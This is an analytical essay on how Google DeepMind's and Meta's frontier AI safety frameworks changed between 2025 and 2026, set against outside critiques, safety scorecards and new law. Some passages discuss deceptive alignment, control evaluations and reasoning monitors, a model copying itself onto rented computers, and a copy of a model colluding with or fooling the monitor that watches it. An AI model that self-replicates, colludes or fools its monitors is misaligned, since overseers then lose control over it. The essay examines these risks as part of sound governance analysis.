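Mowshowitz's complaint about red-teaming is accurate for misuse. In version 1.0, the safety case process included red-team validation before deployment. In version 2.0, Google tests misuse safeguards before release with "assurance evaluations" and threat modelling, and mentions red-teaming only in the step after release. Assurance evaluations might well include attempts to break the safeguards, but Google does not say so. The deceptive alignment section is better because its safety case depends on control evaluations, which are red-teaming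 exercises.

Mowshowitz also regretted that Google had dropped autonomy as a separate risk. The old CCL described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. He thought Google should at least test for this ability and think hard about what to do if a model had it. Google explains in a footnote that the deceptive alignment section now covers most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such a model would require only SL 2 and no heightened deployment safeguards. This only partly justifies the change, because a model might be able to earn money and copy itself without being stealthy, and a test of stealth would not reveal that ability.

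His most persuasive complaint is about the testing schedule. DeepMind had aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 2.0, it only "intends" to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. An alert threshold is supposed to give warning before the next test, so the right threshold depends on the time between tests. In the hacking example, a threshold of 70% is safe if models gain 20 points between tests, but not if Google waits twice as long and they gain 40. Without a schedule, outsiders cannot tell whether Google's thresholds are low enough.

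### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the later versions

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an early test of how version 2.0 would work in public. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, although a spokesperson said it had undergone pre-release testing. Google published a card later that month, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Fortune. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out on 17 June.

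The delay did not necessarily break the framework. Version 2.0 requires an approved safety case only for a model that has reached a CCL, and only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google labelled the model a preview in its model card. Under these rules, a company could let the public use a dangerous model for months before its reviewers approved the safety case, as long as it called the release a preview. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, closed this gap by requiring approval before any external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse CCL.

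Version 3.0 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation. Mowshowitz had complained that persuasion was missing, and the commenter from Google had replied that the company was working on it but that "it just didn't make the publication cut this time". A model reaches the new level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and recommends SL 2, because it expects such harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

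Other changes addressed his complaints more directly. Google listed red-teaming among its pre-deployment tests, and it now compared every misuse CCL with a world without generative AI. It also extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models that reach an ML R&D level. This matters because filters on customers' requests do not restrain a model that Google's own staff use to build its successor. Mowshowitz had said that the framework did not suit AI research well, and Google had said in version 2.0 that it might need other measures.

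However, the thresholds became vaguer. Version 2.0 dropped the example of doubling the pace of AI progress and removed the tenfold cost reduction from the cyber level. Previously, a model reached the lower ML R&D level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. Now it must already have been used that way, so Google might not have to act until the acceleration has begun.

Google also moved closer to the reasoning that Mowshowitz had criticised in Meta's framework. When judging whether its safeguards are adequate, Google may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, because its own release would then add little risk. Unlike Meta in 2025, Google explicitly compares safeguards as well as capabilities, so a rival's well-guarded model would do little to justify releasing a badly guarded one.

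Version 3.0 weakened the section on deceptive alignment most, seven months after Mowshowitz had praised it. Google now described the two instrumental reasoning levels as "illustrative only" and attached no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It also changed its description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents version 3.0 as an expansion of Google's approach to misaligned models, and the safety cases for internal use support that description, but the section on deceptive alignment no longer committed Google to much.

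Version 3.1 restored some of it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers CBRN weapons. The other repeats the definition of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word, and a model that reaches it must undergo periodic assessments of the remaining risk. Google will monitor the model's reasoning in risky internal uses if it finds the risk unacceptable without such safeguards. Level 2, Google's explicit marker for the point at which monitoring stops working, is gone.

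In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier thresholds but finds them poorly defined. Google does not explain how significant harm from a weapon differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has become too stealthy. The reviewer also finds it odd that Google puts a model that might significantly undermine human control under the less serious kind of harm.

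Security improved more clearly. Google raised its recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from SL 2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against disloyal employees and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, an insider-threat team, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. RAND's SL 3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers, so Google has come most of the way towards what Mowshowitz asked for. Google still reserves the measures that prevent one person from accessing the weights alone for SL 3.

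Google has not brought back a fixed testing interval. Under version 3.1, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, then checks whether later versions need a new assessment after further training. This is more definite than "regularly", but an assessment timed to release is poorly suited to dangers that arise earlier, such as theft during training or use inside the company.

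In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google applies both kinds of threshold to a current model. It found that some components of AI research were "getting automated" while humans remained involved, and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Version 2.0 gave the example of a doubled pace, which readers could have compared with that finding, but Google no longer gives a figure for how much acceleration would be significant.

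## Who enforces the promises, and how other observers scored them

When a threshold isn't numerical, someone inside the company has to judge whether a model has crossed it. In February 2025, neither Meta nor Google let outsiders overrule that judgement, and both reserved the right to do less than their frameworks described.

### The escape clauses

| Clause in the 2025 framework | What it weakens | What happened to it in 2026 |
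|---|---|---|
| Meta secures a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Protection against hacking and theft at the critical level | Meta kept it |
| Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether other companies adopt similar ones | The whole framework | Google no longer includes it |
| Google may lower its recommended security if comparable models are already widely available | The security levels | Google reworded and broadened it |

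Meta's clause is the narrowest. A LessWrong commenter thought it made the promise meaningless, because with the same disclaimer Meta could safely offer a million dollars to anyone who asked. That is fair for the promise to secure a critical model, but Meta attached no such condition to its promise to stop developing one. It also left the condition out of its security promise for high-risk models, one level down. On paper, Meta therefore promised firmer protection for a high-risk model than for a critical one, and its 2026 framework has the same mismatch.

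Google's allowance for comparable models makes sense if a rival has already published its weights, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. But Google wrote "widely available", which could also describe a chatbot that has millions of customers but whose developer guards the weights. A thief who stole Google's equivalent model would then gain something new, a copy without any restrictions. Google also required that the comparable models had not "demonstrably" contributed to severe risks, but few harms can be demonstrated soon after a release.

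Version 3.1 fixes the first problem, because the other models must now have weaker security than Google recommends, but it drops the condition about harm. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, which means the least careful company sets the standard if every company reasons this way.

### The stag hunt

Mowshowitz praised Google for saying that the whole industry needed to adopt these protections. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can either catch a hare alone or join the others in hunting a stag. They would all rather share the stag, but they can catch it only if everyone takes part.

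Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and protecting the weights costs each company 1. If either model leaks, both companies lose 10. When both protect their models, each loses only 1. When only one does, it loses 11 and the other loses 10. Each company should therefore protect its model only if it expects the other to do so. Mowshowitz compared this to the old joke about outrunning a bear, except that here you are not safe even if the bear eats someone else's model.

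The LessWrong commenter quoted the same passage, in which Google wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did. The commenter asked whether the Seoul commitments let a company abandon its promises because others were doing worse. The commitments contain no such exception, although they do let companies revise their approach if they explain why.

The text supports both readings, but the commenter's is closer to what Google promised. In a stag hunt, saying "I will go if you go" helps because it gives the others a reason to join. Google did not say that it would adopt the protocols if others did, or specify which companies had to join or how similar their protocols had to be. Google could also do some good by adopting the protocols alone. If it has the most capable model, a thief cannot steal an equally good one elsewhere, so Google's security protects everyone until a rival catches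 up.

The comparison also depends on a leak hurting the companies enough to make protection worthwhile. Suppose that most of the harm falls on the public and each company loses only 0.5 from a leak. A company still loses 1 by protecting its model, so each does better without protection, whatever the other does. The companies now lose least when neither protects its model and the public bears the harm, so this is no longer a stag hunt. An appeal to the industry won't change that, so somebody has to penalize the companies for being careless.

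### Who could say no

Mowshowitz wrongly wrote that Meta's framework had no section on governance "at all". Section 2, "Governance & transparency", describes how Meta plans a model, evaluates it and decides on its release. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". A "leadership team" then asks for more tests or safeguards, or approves the release. The framework does not list refusing release as an option, though its rules for high-risk and critical-risk models would require the team to withhold some of them.

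Still, the section contains little of what Mowshowitz was looking for. Meta does not say who sits on the leadership team, who checks its decisions, or what an employee should do if the company ignores the framework. It does not promise to tell a government about a dangerous model. It also sets no procedure for loosening the rules, which Mowshowitz complained about.

Google was somewhat more specific. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response plan. Google named three internal councils as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined the names with "and/or", which leaves unclear which council has final authority. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. Mowshowitz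 considered this a start, since version 1.0 had no governance section, but wanted a more formal process.

Mowshowitz was too generous about Google's promise to inform governments. He understood it to apply whenever a model triggered one of the listed risks, even if Google then dealt with the risk. The promise covers only a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, Google only "aims" to share information, and only where this would help the development of safe AI. If Google decides that its safeguards are good enough, it need not tell any government that it has built such a model, so a government that might want to check that decision may never learn of it.

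Mowshowitz thought the frameworks as a group lacked robust risk governance, meaning the arrangements that make sure a company does what its policy requires. He endorsed a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for a "minimum viable product" of such arrangements. He singled out two measures that the Centre considered valuable and relatively easy: escalation procedures, which determine who must be told about a worrying test result, and go/no-go decisions, which determine who can allow or block the next step. He wondered why the minimum did not stick more closely to measures like these, and he thought the Centre had put too little weight on culture.

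By these two measures, Google was ahead of Meta in 2025. At Google, reaching an alert threshold triggered a response plan that a council had to approve, whereas at Meta a finding "might prompt discussions" in a central review. Neither company named the person or body that could stop a launch.

### How others scored the frameworks

The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied all the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%.

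The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Only four companies scored anything for having an executive in charge of risk, and neither Meta nor Google was one of them. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint about governance and suggests that much of the problem would be easy to fix. Appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no new research, unlike measuring how much a model helps a would-be terrorist.

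SaferAI also found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. Its researchers warned that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, and Google's allowance for comparable models carries the same danger. The scores cover what companies have written, so a company that keeps modest promises can score worse than one that breaks ambitious ones. Mowshowitz cared more about whether a company would act in good faith, which scoring documents cannot establish.

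Collman, Rogero and Brewer published a harsher critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, in April 2025. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They compared five frameworks, including Meta's first and DeepMind's version 2.0, and objected that none estimated the total risk its company was creating or specified how much would be too much. A company that guards only against the dangers it can foresee is still exposed to the ones it can't.

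Their more practical objection is that the frameworks describe what happens when a model "reaches" a threshold, as if the company would know. A test shows only what a model did under particular conditions, and its true ability may be greater. Collman and colleagues reprinted sentences from the frameworks with the missing words added, so that Google's safeguards applied to models "assessed as" reaching a critical level. The difference matters because if a test misses a dangerous ability, none of the safeguards that depend on that test will start.

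They gave DeepMind credit for covering deceptive alignment and for admitting that monitoring might fail, but asked how it would know when a model had become too capable for its monitor. A weaker AI model used as the monitor might be fooled, and a copy of the same model might collude with the one it was watching. They also thought DeepMind was wrong to treat automated AI research as a form of misuse. They thought the main danger was that the company itself would build something nobody could control, which keeping out thieves and malicious customers would not prevent.

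Collman and colleagues' demand for numerical risk estimates is harder to meet. No one can reliably estimate the chance that a new kind of AI causes a catastrophe, and a figure such as 2% could make a guess look more reliable than it is. They replied that a published guess at least gives critics something definite to dispute, and that NASA publishes such estimates. That is reasonable if the company also publishes its reasoning. Mowshowitz asked for less. He wanted firm rules about what a company would do, which it can write without knowing the odds.

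Collman and colleagues called Anthropic's and DeepMind's frameworks the stronger ones. They agreed with Mowshowitz about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, which he had placed ahead of DeepMind. Their main complaint about OpenAI was that it let itself keep developing models it still rated high risk after safeguards. They were judging OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which was still in force when Mowshowitz wrote, so the disagreement is about that framework's merits.

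The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, which included Meta's April 2026 framework and version 3.1 of DeepMind's.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
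|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |

These four companies are in the same order Mowshowitz put them in in February 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts were grading later documents and the overall grade also covers areas such as user privacy and military work. The gap between DeepMind and Meta has also become small. On safety frameworks alone it is a third of a grade, which hardly fits a contrast between a real framework and an admission of having none. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall, and xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies now rank below it.

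The reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modelling. Their complaint that it did not disclose its thresholds is too sweeping, because Meta published several figures in 2026. For instance, a model stays at moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. The reviewers marked DeepMind down for having no clear decision-maker and no audit.

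The reviewers were most worried about promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, and one reviewer thought DeepMind had effectively voided its own. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework largely supports that view on pausing development, since Google has removed the sentence about a possible pause. But Google requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders, so it can still withhold one.

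### What binds the companies now

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. Developments inside the two companies are more mixed, and their relative positions on governance have nearly reversed since Mowshowitz compared them.

Meta now makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for running the assessments and reports, under a Chief AI Officer who oversees the whole process. Either of them can decide whether a model needs more safeguards or is ready to deploy. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, describing its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead, and to explain any omissions as far as it safely can. It says it will regularly assess the risks of using its models internally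 and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate".

Meta plans to let employees report breaches of the framework confidentially, or anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. But the reports go to Meta's internal governance function and the same two officers, whose decisions an employee may well be complaining about. The Future of Life Institute also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. A good written policy may not reassure staff who saw that happen.

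Meta partly answered Mowshowitz's complaint about amendments. It will review the framework at least once a year, and both officers must confirm any new version, though loosening a rule is no harder than tightening one. Meta also promises to justify each change in a public log, but in the first real entry it gives no reason for softening its promise to stop development.

Google has become vaguer about governance in version 3.1, which no longer names the three councils and refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The governance section is a single paragraph, in which the company says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities but does not describe them. The GovAI reviewer, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, asked who could block a deployment and what would happen if internal teams disagreed. Google has added a yearly review of the framework and its own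 adherence to it, but does not promise to publish the findings. Its promise to inform governments is almost unchanged and still covers only unmitigated risks.

Governments have begun to attach legal consequences to these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

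The fine depends on the company's own wording, so escape clauses now have legal value. If Meta released a frontier model and never published a preparedness report, the breach would be fairly easy to prove, but after the theft of a critical model, California would have to show that better security had been commercially practicable. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than loose ones, though $1 million is a small sum for either Meta or Google.

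The European Union relies less on voluntary promises. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards fail. These requirements come close to what Mowshowitz wanted, and SaferAI found every company weak in this area.

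Google signed the Code in 2025, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta announced that July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, while Google appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework for regulators as well, according to the GovAI reviewer. If so, the AI Office has the same reason as Mowshowitz to ask Google which body can stop a release.
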